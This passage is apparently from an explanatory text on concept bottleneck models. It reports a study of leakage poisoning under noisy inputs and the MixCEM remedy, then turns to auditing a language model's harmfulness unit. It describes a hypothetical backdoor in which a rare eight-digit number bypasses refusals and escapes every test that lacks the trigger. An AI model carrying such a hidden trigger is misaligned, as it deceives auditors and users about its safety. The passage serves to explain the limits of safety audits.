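These limits apply only to inputs from the same source as the tests. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied how changed inputs affect concept edits. They trained image classifiers on clean images, added random black and white specks to the test images, and then set the concepts to their true values by hand. This imitates an expert who can still read a noisy x-ray that confuses the network.

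On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they compared a standard concept bottleneck with a concept embedding model, whose vectors for each concept also carry other information from the input. With every concept set correctly, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 90.6% | 75.3% |

Once someone has set every concept to a fixed value, nothing from the image reaches the standard model's output, so its results are the same with or without noise. In the embedding model, the extra information remains after the edits, and noise turns it into something unlike what the output half was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A test on clean images alone would have favoured the embedding model by 1.3 points and would not have shown the 15-point drop.

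As a remedy, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose MixCEM, which gives each concept a fixed vector plus a residual that depends on the input. MixCEM multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the estimated probability that the concept is present and H is its entropy in bits. The residual keeps 92% of its strength at p̂ = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This works because noisy images tend to make concept estimates less certain, which shrinks the residual. With all concepts set, MixCEM's accuracy on celebrity photographs still fell with noise, from 69.2% to 62.5%. However, they found that it generally responded to edits on noisy images much better than earlier models with side paths.

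This gives an overseer only partial protection. The residual is strongest when the concept estimate is confident, which includes ordinary English requests, where the side path may hold a copy of S. It also stays on when the unit is confidently wrong, as when a harmfulness unit gives a low reading for everything in Welsh.

Rare triggers are even harder to rule out. Suppose a model bypasses its harmfulness unit only when a request contains one particular eight-digit number. Even if every test request contained a random eight-digit number, 3,000 tests would have only a 0.003% chance of including the right one. A user who knows the number can include it every time. Without the trigger, the model gives the same outputs, probe results and swap results as a model with no bypass, so no analysis of tests that lack the trigger can tell the two apart.

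### What an auditor could state

Suppose a language model passes every test above. The auditor couldn't truthfully say that it has no bypass, or that its side path carries no information about harm. A truthful statement would be closer to this:

Reviewers judged 3,000 independently written pairs of English requests to differ only in harmfulness. Swapping the side paths within each pair never changed whether this version of the network refused either request. With 95% confidence, swapping would change the decision for fewer than 0.1% of pairs from the same source. Of the probes tried, the strongest predicted harmfulness no better from the concept layer and side path together than from the concept layer alone. Editing the harmfulness unit had no measurable effect on the other labelled concepts in these requests. The tests did not cover other languages, later versions of the network, or requests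 designed to defeat it.
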